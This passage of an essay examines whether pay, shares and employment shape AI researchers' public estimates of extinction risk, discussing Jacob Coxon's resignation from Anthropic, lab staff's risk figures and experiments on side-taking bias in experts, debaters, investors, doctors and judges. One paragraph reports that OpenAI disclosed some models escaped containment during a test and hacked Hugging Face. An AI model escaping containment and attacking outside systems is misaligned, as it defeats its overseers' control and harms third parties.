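Some people stay quiet about AI companies for reasons other than contracts or pay. *What just happened?*, an essay on the AI safety community, describes people who were emotionally and strategically committed to almost never calling out bad arguments for building AI, and a community that rarely criticised the companies until recently. Someone at a nonprofit who had no shares in a lab and no agreement with it might still have kept quiet because she hoped to influence it. If she now criticises the lab,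 she has changed her tactics but may have the same opinion of it as before.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon is the best-documented recent leaver, and his financial interests are easier to trace than most people's. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, and employees there must stay for six months before they receive any shares. Mills (2026) first reported, in *Scoop*, that he had given up his equity to leave. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, he still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

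Coxon's immediate financial interest was to wait two months before resigning. It is also hard to see how he would profit from the warning itself. A person with OpenAI shares might gain from an attack on Anthropic, but Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". This doesn't prove that he is right about AI, but it makes greed an unlikely explanation for what he said.

How he came to believe it is less clear. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that he spent his young adulthood among London's rationalists, who had discussed the dangers of superintelligence for years. He then traded commodities before joining OpenAI, so he had probably met the arguments before any lab paid him. But his friends didn't think he was especially likely to give up an AI job for ethical reasons, and he wasn't prominent among San Francisco's safety advocates. He made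 no public estimate in 2023 that would show how worried he was when he started.

If his own account is right, Jacob Coxon's trust in AI companies did change. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reports that he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for putting safety first. Months later he said that neither company was acting responsibly. Yet he told Axios that he had never personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead. He complained that pressure to race would make people cut corners. He could have made that judgement about incentives from outside, although seeing the race from inside may have made it more vivid. A week before he resigned, he had switched from training models to studying how to make them safer, but this didn't relieve his "feeling of impending doom".

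Critics saw the spread of Coxon's post as a campaign. In *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, Ough (2026) reports researcher Parker Thayer's claim that well-known AI pessimists spread the post in its first minutes and belonged to the same funding networks as the labs. Thayer named two donors, Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helps fund the Survival and Flourishing Fund and has also invested in Anthropic. Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and only then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice.

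If Thayer is right about the first few minutes, that would help explain why the post drew more than 115 million views, but it would do little to explain why Coxon wrote it. Donors who pay for a network of people with large audiences can make one man's opinion famous without influencing it. A company can use honest scientists to mislead a field through the same mechanism, which works equally well if the opinion is correct.

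Anthropic employees mostly recognized their own views in Coxon's comments. The Straits Times quotes an internal chat in which one employee wrote, "It's what we've all been saying", and another said that Coxon had taken "the group chat public". These messages are better evidence of what employees think than most interviews, because they were written to colleagues rather than reporters, though the employees' bosses could presumably read them. They suggest that at least some of the staff already shared the worry that his resignation revealed. Coxon himself rejects the word "whistleblower" because, he says, he revealed no secrets and only said in public what researchers say in private.

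### Warnings from people whom labs still pay

Being paid by a lab does not reliably keep employees quiet about extinction. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon, writing, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, was much more pessimistic than Hubinger.

Their estimates look odd beside those of people who have left:

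| Person | Payer at the time | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind | At least 10% | AI causes human extinction |
| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic | More than 10% | Extinction within a decade, without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Marcus Williams | OpenAI | 70% | Extinction, without such intervention |
| Geoffrey Irving | Resolution (formerly OpenAI, DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute) | About 50% | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI |
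| Daniel Kokotajlo | His own nonprofit (formerly OpenAI) | About 80% | AI kills everyone |

Five people are too few to establish a pattern, and Williams alone breaks the one the table would otherwise show, in which people on a lab's payroll say 10% and people who have left say 50% or more. The estimates also rest on different assumptions. Hubinger and Williams assumed that governments and labs do nothing further, while Irving and Kokotajlo were judging the future as they expect it to go. Irving also denies that his figure is precise. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he explains that he chose something like a coin flip because several fundamental debates about AI remain open, and he calls for a pause.

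Even if researchers who leave an employer really do differ from those who stay in what they say publicly about AI risk, the difference could arise because people with certain views are more likely to leave, because those who stay are more cautious about what they say, or because new colleagues influence those who left.

Nanda and Irving also appear in the interviews that Palisade Research filmed with current and former lab employees. Palisade says in *About Palisade* that it aims to slow potentially dangerous research, and SMARTmania notes that Palisade broadly agrees with Coxon. Palisade had filmed 22 interviews and published 12. The only person in the series who had worked at Anthropic was Jeffrey Ladish, who left because he thought AI needed real government oversight and has since led Palisade. Palisade was paying Ladish at the time, so the series included nobody then paid by Anthropic.

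Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, blames the labs for how few current employees speak publicly about extinction. He writes that labs discourage staff from discussing it, mainly through office culture and sometimes by withholding permission, especially at Anthropic. If the warnings were marketing, he argues, the companies wouldn't be silencing the people who give them. This works well against the simple claim that the warnings are marketing, but less well if, as suggested earlier, labs gain from talk of danger in general and lose from warnings about a particular model. Hubinger's remarks are also hard to reconcile with a strict ban at Anthropic.

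Phuong candidly advised viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her, but this advice is difficult to follow. Her salary could tempt her to play down the danger or to advertise how powerful the product is. She didn't say which way viewers should correct, and knowing that she is paid doesn't help them do so unless they also know which temptation is stronger.

Nanda's reason for staying at DeepMind may be more revealing than his 10% risk estimate. He said that he would leave if he didn't believe his work was directly reducing the risk, and that the companies wouldn't stop building these systems if he left. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* describes this reasoning as understandable but disconcerting. Nanda may be correct, but if pay biases any of his beliefs, it is most likely the belief that a decent person can work at DeepMind, because his salary depends on that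 belief and not on the 10% estimate. A survey of risk estimates alone would miss this. Irving, who has left both labs, told Reuters that the companies overestimate how far they face a pure coordination problem, and that they could simply stop on their own.

The largest collective statement is the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026. According to Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde*, more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic called for a collective slowdown. They are too many to dismiss as a few eccentrics, and they were asking for something that could reduce the value of their own shares. But a slowdown that binds every lab costs an employee less than one that binds only her own, since no competitor gets ahead. The signers are also a small part of the four companies' workforces, and nobody knows how many of the others disagreed,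 were afraid to sign, or never read the letter.

By November, employees were arguing with their leaders. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) summarises an Axios report based on more than two dozen anonymous interviews. Some staff believed that the models inside the labs had become too powerful ever to release, and suspected that executives cared too much about winning the race. Other researchers thought people would be able to outsmart and control AI however powerful it became.

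Colleagues who own shares in the same company evidently disagree about almost everything that matters here, so shares alone can't determine what a person thinks, though they might have some effect. Executives usually own far more than junior staff, and in this account the executives were the ones who wanted to carry on. But they also founded or chose to run these companies, answer to investors, and see different information, so one would expect the same disagreement whether or not money influenced their judgement.

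### Whose changes of mind become news

Well-known cases are a very unrepresentative sample of researchers who change employer. Suppose 1,000 researchers leave frontier labs. While there, 100 became more worried, 100 became less worried, and 800 stayed the same. Half of those who became more worried say so publicly and make the news, while only two of those who became less worried write anything. The public then reads about 50 people who became more worried and two who became less worried, and naturally concludes that working at a lab makes people more worried, even though the average effect in this example is zero.

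People also leave for reasons that have little to do with extinction. Sofia Liguori, the DeepMind engineer whose BBC interview drew attention to the British contracts, resigned over Google's work with the American and Israeli militaries, as did her colleague Andreas Kirsch. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained to the Associated Press that talk of existential risk was drawing attention away from existing dangers, such as the use of AI in war. Anyone who counts resignations as support for the extinction thesis has to exclude these people, or at least find out what they think of it.

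The timing of the recent statements makes them even harder to interpret. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped containment during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. The Straits Times reports that employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind met to discuss what to do, and that many agreed AI was advancing too fast. Roy Bahat, who runs an investment firm, said that sober researchers who had prided themselves on being even-handed were "now sounding terrified".

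An event like that influences people in every kind of job at once. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google in the autumn because he thought AI was progressing too fast and his team was designing chips to speed it up. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano, who had left OpenAI five years earlier, said in September that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". If either man had taken a new job in June, his statement would have appeared to be the result of the new employer's influence.

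## Experiments that assign people a side or a financial stake

In the surveys and public statements, researchers and their employers had already chosen each other. An experimenter can instead assign people to employers at random. Suppose a draw sends 100 of the 200 invented researchers to a lab and the other 100 to a safety nonprofit. The draw has nothing to do with their opinions, so each employer starts with about 50 worried people. The two groups' averages would rarely differ by more than 2 points, compared with 9.6 points when the researchers sorted themselves. In the earlier formula, F₀ − U is the difference that would have existed without any funding, and random assignment brings it close to zero. If a large gap appears later, something after the draw must have caused it.

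Even with random assignment, selective exit might still explain a difference in views if worried people quit the lab, so careful experimenters try to keep measuring those who drop out. Participants may also say what they think the experimenter wants to hear. Experimenters can't randomly assign people to careers in AI, so the relevant experiments involve expert witnesses, mock lawsuits, student debaters and small investors.

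### Professionals who judge risk for a client

The closest parallel to an AI researcher judging risk for an employer is a psychologist assessing how dangerous an offender is. Many people suspected that these psychologists lean towards whichever side hires them, but trial records can't confirm it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains that prosecutors and defence lawyers look for experts they have reason to believe will support their case. This funder selection would produce a gap between the two sides' experts even if no client ever influenced an expert's score.

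To get round the problem, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review offenders' files. They led some to believe that they were consulting for the prosecution and others for the defence. In fact, everyone scored the same four files from old cases, according to Big Think.

The experts used two standard instruments for assessing risk. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give the offenders higher scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The difference was up to 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, that difference would put the average prosecution expert above about 80% of the defence experts. Murrie said the team was surprised by how easily it found the effect.

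Experts on both sides did the same paid work, so the difference came from whom they thought they were helping. But there was no neutral group, so the comparison can't show whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's too low, or both. Comparing a safety nonprofit with a lab has the same limitation.

The experts were paid for reviewing the files, not for scoring accurately, so some could have knowingly given scores they didn't believe. Their later reaction suggests that most did not. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, Murrie and Boccaccini later sent the participants their scores to show them how they compared, and the experts still didn't recognise the bias in themselves. Randy Otto, another forensic psychologist, described his profession's attitude as "it's a problem, but it's not a problem for me". The experiment covered a single assignment, so it doesn't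 show whether an expert's judgement would stay biased after they stopped working for the client.

### Learning the side before or after the evidence

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) reports an experiment that assigned every participant a side and varied when they learned which side it was. Lecture slides by Autor (2006), *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, describe the procedure. Pairs of participants read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. Each person wrote down what a neutral third party would consider a fair settlement and guessed what the judge had awarded. A guess within $5,000 of the true figure earned a $1 bonus. The pair then bargained over $10, with each dollar standing for $10,000 of damages, and paid legal fees for every five-minute round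 that ended without a deal.

Some pairs learned which of them was the plaintiff and which the defendant before reading the testimony, while others learned it only after reading everything and writing their estimates. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021), which compiles results from experiments of this kind, reports that learning the side first widened the difference between the plaintiff's and defendant's guesses by about $25,500, a large amount in a case where the judge awarded $30,560.

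The two groups had the same evidence, roles and bonus, so the difference must come from knowing one's side while reading. The experiment tested whether people find it easier to interpret information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) also attributes the bias to selective evaluation of information, which is motivated reasoning, as in the earlier example of the lab employee with two reports.

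Because accurate guesses earned money, the participants probably believed what they wrote. The reward was only a dollar, but they were bargaining over only ten. The experiment lasted one session, so it provides little evidence about whether the bias lasts. Thompson and Loewenstein's *Egocentric interpretations of fairness* (1992) reports an earlier bargaining experiment in which the bias was stronger before the two sides negotiated than afterwards.

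Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment and found the same effects at about half the size. The effect on guesses about the judge's award was 0.39 standard deviations, compared with 0.93 in the original, and the effect on views of a fair settlement was 0.65, compared with 1.09. In 2021 Schwardmann and colleagues knew of no other exact replication among the experiments they compiled, so some of the other published effects may also be too large.

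Two of those experiments used commissions, which are closer to pay. In the first, by Chen and Gesche, some financial advisers in a laboratory game could earn a commission by recommending a particular investment. Those advisers were 17 percentage points more likely to choose it for themselves, with real money at stake, which they can't have done merely to please a client. In the second, by Gneezy and others, 900 online workers reviewed investments for someone else. The share who believed the client would prefer the product that paid a commission differed by 34 percentage points depending on whether they learned of the commission before or after the review. But that experiment did not reward accurate answers.

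In a follow-up, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1998) required some participants to list the weaknesses in their own case before bargaining. According to Autor's slides, these participants showed much less bias.

### Arguing a position

Schwardmann and colleagues tested whether skilled, experienced debaters also persuade themselves outside the laboratory. At international debating tournaments, organisers randomly assign each team to support or oppose a motion, and speakers have 15 minutes to prepare without looking anything up. Debaters know the assignment is random, so they can't infer from it that their side is right. The researchers surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four tournaments, two in person in 2019 and two online in 2020 and 2021.

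The debaters estimated how likely certain factual statements were to be true. For a motion regretting free movement within the European Union, one statement was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. Debaters also estimated the chance that the motion's supporters would win most of the other parallel debates. This measured how strong they thought the case was, separately from their own skill. More accurate answers gave them a better chance of winning a cash prize of €5 or €50 in the online tournaments and €30 in the others.

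Before the debaters knew the motion or their side, the future supporters and opponents had the same factual beliefs on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, each side leaned towards its own case:

| Debaters | Gap between sides in factual beliefs | Gap between sides in confidence in the case |
|---|---|---|
| All, before the debate | 7.2 points | 5.9 points |
| All, after the debate | 5.1 points | 7.9 points |
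| Less experienced, before the debate | 10.0 points | 5.8 points |
| More experienced, before the debate | 4.1 points | 6.2 points |
| With a €5 prize, before the debate | 7.5 points | 9.0 points |
| With a €50 prize, before the debate | 8.1 points | 5.0 points |

The gaps remained after debaters had spent an hour hearing the other side. The gap in confidence grew less than it appears to have, because the figure after the debate comes only from the online tournaments, where the gap was already 6.9 points beforehand. When the prize was ten times larger, the gap in confidence was smaller, but the difference was within the margin of error. Debaters seem to have believed their answers, since they were giving up a chance of winning money.

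Fifteen minutes of preparation evidently changed debaters' factual beliefs more than their willingness to support a cause. When they divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion, the two sides did not differ significantly before the debate and differed only slightly afterwards.

The effect on factual beliefs lasted at least until the next day, when it was still about 80% as large as it had been after the debates. The team could not contact the debaters again once the tournaments ended. One source of the bias was that debaters had prepared more arguments for their own side, nearly one more on average, and did not fully allow for this when judging the case. Experienced judges at the tournaments expected the bias but overestimated it at the online events, predicting a gap of 10.5 points in factual beliefs when the actual gap was 7.8.

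The effects were about a quarter of a standard deviation for factual beliefs and for confidence, and close to zero for donations. The average across all three is about a fifth of the average effect in the laboratory experiments. Effects varied widely between motions, and on some topics debaters' factual beliefs didn't move towards their assigned side.

### Owning shares

*How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences* (Margalit and Shayo, 2021) came closer to the position of a lab employee with shares, since none of the participants described above owned part of the organisation whose side they took. From a national sample of about 2,700 adults in England, 60% of whom had never bought shares, Margalit and Shayo randomly chose 1,560 to receive £50 to invest in real companies over six weeks in 2016. About 520 others received nothing. Participants answered questions about politics in a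 survey that looked different and didn't mention the investments, so they had little reason to tailor their answers to the experiment.

People who invested in real shares moved to the right on questions about inequality, redistribution and the role of luck in success. The shift equalled 11–14% of the difference between Labour and Conservative voters, according to Margalit and Shayo's VoxEU summary, *How financial markets shape social values and political views*. The investors also became about 7.5 percentage points more likely to support letting citizens invest their national insurance contributions in the stock market. A follow-up survey a year later found that the shift in values had largely persisted. This is the longest-lasting effect in the four main experiments, although the stake was only £50. Questions about fairness have no correct answer, so the experiment could not reward accuracy.

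The experiment used two smaller groups to test what had caused the change. One invested imaginary money in the same shares, and the other invested real money in assets linked to the results of American baseball teams. Neither group's values changed significantly. This is only weak evidence that people must own real shares for their values to change, because each group had only about 310 people. The margins of error in the full results, reported in Margalit and Shayo's 2017 draft *How do Markets Shape Preferences?*, are wide enough that imaginary shares could have had the same effect as real ones.

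The draft also shows how dropout can complicate an experiment. Of the people assigned to invest, 28% never made an investment, and just under 18% of the whole sample missed at least one of the final surveys. Margalit and Shayo therefore compared everyone assigned to invest, including those who never did, with everyone in the control group. Comparing only those who invested with the control group would have reintroduced self-selection.

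Margalit and Shayo attribute the change to growing familiarity with markets and less distrust of them. Simple self-interest doesn't explain it well, because the change had little to do with how much people gained or lost. If they are right, owning shares influenced people's values partly by teaching them how markets work, and an outsider could reasonably regard some of the change as learning.

A related experiment in Israel moved people the other way politically. Jha and Shayo (2019), in *Valuing Peace*, randomly gave voters Israeli or Palestinian financial assets, without any political message. The voters shifted towards parties more supportive of the peace process and became more aware of the economic risks of conflict. Owning assets may make people pay attention to whatever could affect those assets, but it doesn't push them towards one end of politics.

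More recent research suggests that how people earn their pay can change their values even when their employer isn't promoting a cause. In *Markets and morality*, Chen and Reinhart (2025) randomly assigned workers in several countries to different pay conditions. In low-income countries, workers who had to compete for their pay became more committed to judging acts by moral rules instead of their consequences. It is hard to see whose interest this change would serve, so the effects of pay may not always favour the payer.

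### What differs for AI researchers

The findings on forensic experts apply most directly to people who judge whether a particular AI model is safe to release. Like the experts, they examine limited evidence, exercise judgement and know which answer would suit the client. A lab's employees can less easily tell which estimate of extinction risk would suit the lab, since talk of danger might advertise its product or invite regulation. The experiments therefore give more reason to expect bias in a lab's safety assessment of its own model than in its employees' estimates of extinction risk. At a nonprofit whose donors want to reduce extinction risk, the expected bias is in the same direction for both kinds of judgement.

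Jobs may influence beliefs more strongly than experiments do because they last much longer. The tournaments offer some support for this. Left- and right-leaning debaters differed by 4.6 points in their factual beliefs before the debates and by 1.4 afterwards, while the gap between debaters assigned to opposite sides was much more stable. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that disagreement persists when people have to keep arguing for their side. A researcher who spends years writing grant proposals about the danger of AI, or explaining to reporters why her company is responsible, argues for one side far more than a student debater does.

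The financial stakes are also far larger in AI, but a larger stake needn't have a larger effect. Schwardmann and colleagues cite a study by Di Tella and others in which squatters who received property rights almost at random, a stake worth far more than £50 of shares, came to hold more pro-market beliefs. On the other hand, in a 1959 experiment, Festinger and Carlsmith paid people to tell others that a boring task was enjoyable. Those who received $1 later rated the task 1.8 points higher, on a scale from −5 to 5, than people who received nothing, while those who received $20 rated it only 0.4 points higher. The usual explanation is that $20 is a good enough reason to say something one doesn't believe, but people who said it for $1 prefer to think they meant it. If so, modestly paid nonprofit staff could be more prone to persuade themselves than lab employees with valuable shares. The experiment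 had only 20 people in each group and didn't reward honest ratings, so it is a weak basis for that conclusion, but it is enough to show that influence need not increase with pay.

The bias could be weaker in people who choose their own side. Researchers who studied the arguments about AI before they had an employer resemble the pairs who read the testimony before learning their side, and those pairs showed much less bias. A researcher who already agrees with her employer also has less room to shift her views toward the employer's. But new models and test results appear every few months, and she evaluates them already knowing which side she is on. Forming her views before she was hired may therefore reduce bias in how she judges the old arguments but not in how she judges the latest model.

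Knowing the subject protects against this bias only partly, at most. The forensic experts were biased despite being experienced professionals. More experienced debaters showed less than half as much bias as the others in their factual beliefs, but no less in their confidence in the case. AI researchers may therefore be good at judging, for example, how often a model fails a test, but still be vulnerable to bias when they judge the strength of the overall argument for danger. Their estimates of extinction risk depend mostly on the second kind of judgement.

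AI researchers also have to answer critics, often in public, but this may reduce their bias less than having to state the opposing case themselves. An hour of skilled criticism did little to reduce debaters' bias. In the lawsuit experiment, requiring participants to write down the weaknesses in their own case worked much better.

These considerations don't yield an estimate of how much of the gap in AI comes from funding influence, and a crude calculation shows that the range of possibilities is wide. The median risk estimate was 10% among AI researchers in the 2024 survey and 25% among the leaders in AI safety. The debaters' gap of 7 points near the middle of the scale is equivalent, in odds, to the difference between 10% and about 13%. The average effect in the laboratory experiments was more than three times as large, which would correspond to the difference between 10% and about 22%.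 Influence would therefore explain a small part of the gap in AI if a job had the same effect as a debating assignment, and most of it if a job had the same effect as an average laboratory task.

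## Studies of job changes and payments in other professions

In the mid-1990s, doctors disagreed in print about whether calcium-channel antagonists, a class of drugs for high blood pressure and heart disease, were safe. In *Conflict-of-Interest in the Debate over Calcium-Channel Antagonists*, Stelfox and colleagues (1998) classified articles about the controversy from March 1995 to September 1996 as supportive, neutral or critical, and asked their authors about financial ties to drug companies. Of the supportive authors, 96% had ties to a company that made the drugs, compared with 60% of neutral authors and 37% of critics.

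This result has the same ambiguity as the AI surveys. The companies may have changed doctors' minds with fees and travel, or they may have chosen speakers from among doctors who already praised the drugs. A cardiologist whose own patients had done well on the drugs would also have been more willing to accept an invitation. Stelfox and colleagues had no record of the doctors' views before they were first paid, so the study could not distinguish between these explanations.

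The percentages give the share of supporters who had ties, which is different from the share of authors with ties who were supporters. If the three groups had been equal in size, only about half of the authors with ties to the makers would have supported the drugs and the rest would have been neutral or critical, so a tie did not determine what an author wrote.

Stelfox and colleagues also asked about ties to makers of competing drugs, who stood to gain if the critics won. Counting ties to any drug company raises the share of critics with ties only from 37% to 43%. Few critics therefore had ties only to rival companies, so money from rivals probably doesn't explain much of the criticism.

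Other researchers have made more progress by following the same people over time. Unlike the experimenters who assigned people a side or a stake, these researchers had no control over who took a job or a payment. But they knew when each person took one, so they could compare what that person did before and after.

### Comparing doctors with themselves

Carey, Lieber and Miller (2021), in *Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D*, had the dates that Stelfox and colleagues lacked. American drug companies must report what they give to doctors, including meals. Carey and colleagues linked the 2013–2015 reports to prescriptions under Medicare Part D, the federal programme that covers prescription drugs, mainly for people over 65.

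Drug companies' sales representatives have good reason to visit doctors who already prescribe a lot. Suppose one doctor prescribes a drug 20 times a month and gets a free lunch from its maker, while another prescribes it five times and gets nothing. We can infer little about the lunch's effect from the difference of 15 prescriptions, because the first doctor may have already been prescribing the drug that often for years.

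A *fixed effect* solves this problem by giving each doctor her own baseline. The researchers in effect subtract a doctor's average from each of her monthly figures, which leaves only how much more or less she prescribed than usual that month. This removes the influence of anything about her that stays the same, such as her training or a long-standing preference for the drug. Carey and colleagues used a separate baseline for each combination of doctor and drug, since a doctor may have always liked one of a company's products but not another.

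A fixed effect can't remove anything that changes over time. These two invented doctors both accept a lunch:

| Prescriptions per month | 3 months before | 2 months before | 1 month before | 1 month after | 2 months after | 3 months after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady doctor | 20 | 20 | 20 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| Rising doctor | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 |

Both doctors average 20 prescriptions before the lunch and 23 after it, so a simple before-and-after comparison would put the lunch's effect at three extra prescriptions for each. But the rising doctor was already adding one a month and would have reached the same numbers without the lunch. Her earlier climb is an example of a *pre-trend*, in which the behavior of people who will later receive a payment is already changing differently from that of people who won't.

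Researchers look for pre-trends with an *event study*. They line up everyone's records by months before or after the event rather than by calendar date, so "one month after" means April for a doctor paid in March and November for a doctor paid in October. They estimate the gap between paid and unpaid doctors separately for each month. If the gap stays level until the payment and then widens, the payment is a plausible cause, but if the gap was already widening before the payment, something else was probably affecting it.

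Carey and colleagues found that doctors prescribed more of a company's drug in the months just after receiving a payment connected with it. Before the payment, there was no sign that their prescribing was following a different trend from that of unpaid doctors. Targeting by the companies could explain why paid doctors already prescribed more before the payment, but it doesn't easily explain an increase that starts when the payment arrives.

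A steady gap in prescribing before the meal doesn't rule out every other cause. A sales representative may visit because she has heard that a doctor is about to join a clinic with more patients who need the drug, in which case prescriptions would rise even without the meal. The meal also usually comes with a sales talk, so a doctor could be responding to the food, to true and useful information in the talk, or to both.

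To check whether doctors had learned something useful, Carey and colleagues gathered data on how well the drugs in three major classes worked. After a payment, doctors prescribed slightly less effective drugs, although the difference was too small to matter much to patients. If the sales talks had mainly taught doctors which drugs were best, the quality of their prescriptions should have improved.

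Carey and colleagues found a limit to this influence when they studied five major drugs that lost their patents, which opened the market to cheap generic copies. Doctors who had taken money from the brand's maker moved their patients to the generic as quickly as other doctors did. This is a fairly weak test of the payments' influence, because American pharmacists can often substitute a generic themselves unless the doctor objects.

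Doctors can also change what they prescribe without changing their opinion of the drugs. A doctor who thinks two drugs are equally good might choose the one whose sales representative brought lunch.

### Politics at work

Party registration reflects belief more closely than prescriptions do, and American voter files record it. In *Political Sorting in the U.S. Labor Market*, Chinoy and Koenen combined these files with online résumés to follow 34.5 million people. A Democrat's or Republican's coworker was 10% more likely to share their party than local party shares would predict. In a town split evenly between the two parties, for example, about 55% of a Democrat's coworkers would be Democrats instead of 50%.

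Chinoy and Koenen measured both explanations for the gap, which researchers rarely do. To measure influence, they used the timing of job changes, much as Carey and colleagues used the timing of payments. Workers who had not committed to a party tended to adopt the politics of a new workplace, but those already registered as Democrats or Republicans did not. The average effect was too small to produce the segregation in the data.

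To measure self-selection, Chinoy and Koenen ran two survey experiments in which people chose between jobs that differed in pay and politics. The median Democrat or Republican would give up about 3% of annual pay for a similar job that suited their politics. Chinoy and Koenen calculate that this preference is strong enough to produce roughly the political segregation they observed.

So people mostly chose workplaces that already suited them, and the exceptions were those who arrived without a firm view. If the same is true in AI, an employer could more easily influence a new graduate who has hardly thought about extinction than someone who has argued about it for years.

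But party registration is a crude measure of political views. A registered Republican could become much more sympathetic to Democratic policies after five years in a new office and never change her registration. Registration can pick up changes in uncommitted workers' views more easily, because they can join a party without leaving another. Some of the difference between committed and uncommitted workers could therefore come from how registration works.

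Political donations can show smaller shifts, since a person can give a little more to one candidate without changing party. *How the Workplace Affects Employee Political Contributions* (Stuckatz, 2021) compares donations by employees at 12,737 American public companies with donations by the companies' political action committees (PACs), the funds through which companies support candidates. Between 2003 and 2018, 16.7% of employees' donations went to candidates their employer's PAC also supported.

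Some of this overlap must come from things that employer and employee have in common, such as a popular local senator. Stuckatz therefore followed each pairing of a company and a legislator over time, so that a lasting preference for the legislator would not affect the results. Both executives and ordinary staff gave more to the politicians their company supported. He also looked at companies whose PACs had abruptly changed how much they gave to each party. Their employees' donations shifted modestly in the same direction.

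The employees' donations matched their company's most closely for powerful and moderate politicians who were valuable to the business. Stuckatz takes this as a sign of investment, so the employees were probably not adopting their employer's ideology. An employee of a defence contractor might give to the chair of the committee that buys its aircraft because her job depends on the contract, without changing her opinions on tax or abortion. In the terms used for AI researchers, her employer has influenced her public behaviour but perhaps not her held view.

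A company's total donations can also change because its staff changes. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Politics at Work* summarises research on Brazilian firms whose workforces changed sharply in political make-up after an owner switched party. Sharing a party did more to match workers with firms than sharing a gender or race did, particularly in jobs with a lot of personal contact. This is selection by employers, but it would look like influence in the firm's totals alone. This is less of a problem for Stuckatz's result, because a public company is unlikely to replace much of its staff as quickly as its PAC can redirect money. Still, the clearest evidence of influence would come from the donations of individual employees who stayed throughout.

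### What a course in economics does to judges and students

Between 1976 and 1999, almost half of America's federal judges attended the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges, an intensive course that the legal scholar Henry Manne set up. The course was part of the law-and-economics movement, which encourages lawyers to judge rules by their economic effects. In *As if the Last 30 Years Never Happened*, Naidu and Ash (2018) trace the movement's origins to conservative foundations and political entrepreneurs. Critics could reasonably suspect that the movement's backers wanted friendlier courts.

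In *Ideas Have Consequences*, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026) compared each judge's decisions before and after the course, using every published opinion of the federal appeals courts and a million criminal sentences from the lower federal courts. After the course, judges used more economic language in their opinions. They also ruled against regulatory agencies more often, favoured weaker enforcement of competition law, reached more conservative decisions in economic cases and gave longer prison sentences.

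Conservative judges may have been keener to attend. Comparing each judge with her own baseline accounts for any conservatism she had all along, but not for a rightward drift that led her to apply. Ash and colleagues reply that the course was popular with judges of every background, regularly had more applicants than places and admitted them in order of application. The year in which a judge got in therefore depended partly on how quickly she applied. Judges who were becoming interested in economics may still have applied sooner, but this system left much less room for selection than invitations from the organisers would have.

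One figure in Ash and colleagues' 2017 draft is harder to interpret. The draft reported that after the Supreme Court gave judges more freedom over sentences in *United States v. Booker* (2005), attendees' sentences were 20% harsher, or about ten months longer. The training had ended by 1999, so such an effect would be remarkably long-lasting. But that timing also means the figure compares attendees with other judges as both groups gained discretion, rather than judges before and after they attended. If attendees had always been more inclined to harshness, the old rules might have hidden it until 2005.

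The 2017 draft also found that judges who worked alongside attendees began to use more economic language. If ideas spread this way, the course also influenced judges who did not attend, and comparing them with attendees understates its effect. The same problem arises in the drug company simulation, where the scientists the company favoured influenced colleagues it had never paid.

Federal judges have lifetime appointments and draw their salaries from the government rather than the movement's backers, so a judge could ignore everything she heard on the course without losing her job or pay. Any change came through arguments, new acquaintances or perhaps gratitude for the hospitality. Only gratitude would count as funding influence in the narrow sense, but a donor who wanted different rulings might not care about the distinction.

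Many economists believe that economists are more selfish than other people and that their training made them so. *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?* (Frey and Meier, 2003) tested this using records of about 28,000 students at the University of Zurich over five semesters. When they registered each semester, students chose whether to give a few francs to two funds for fellow students in need.

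Students first decided whether to donate before their first lecture, so studying economics can't have influenced that decision. If the training made people selfish, economics students should start out as generous as other students and give less as they progress. Frey and Meier found no such decline. Business students gave the least, which Frey and Meier attributed to the kind of people who choose the subject, not to the training.

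Ticking a box to give a few francs is a weak test of character, however. Many students may have repeated their choice from the previous semester out of habit, which would hide a change in their attitudes. A student might keep giving to the fund for years while becoming much more sympathetic to profit and competition. The result is good evidence that economics courses don't make students stingier in this situation, but weaker evidence of how the courses affect their views on economics.

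### When the employer has a stake in the answer

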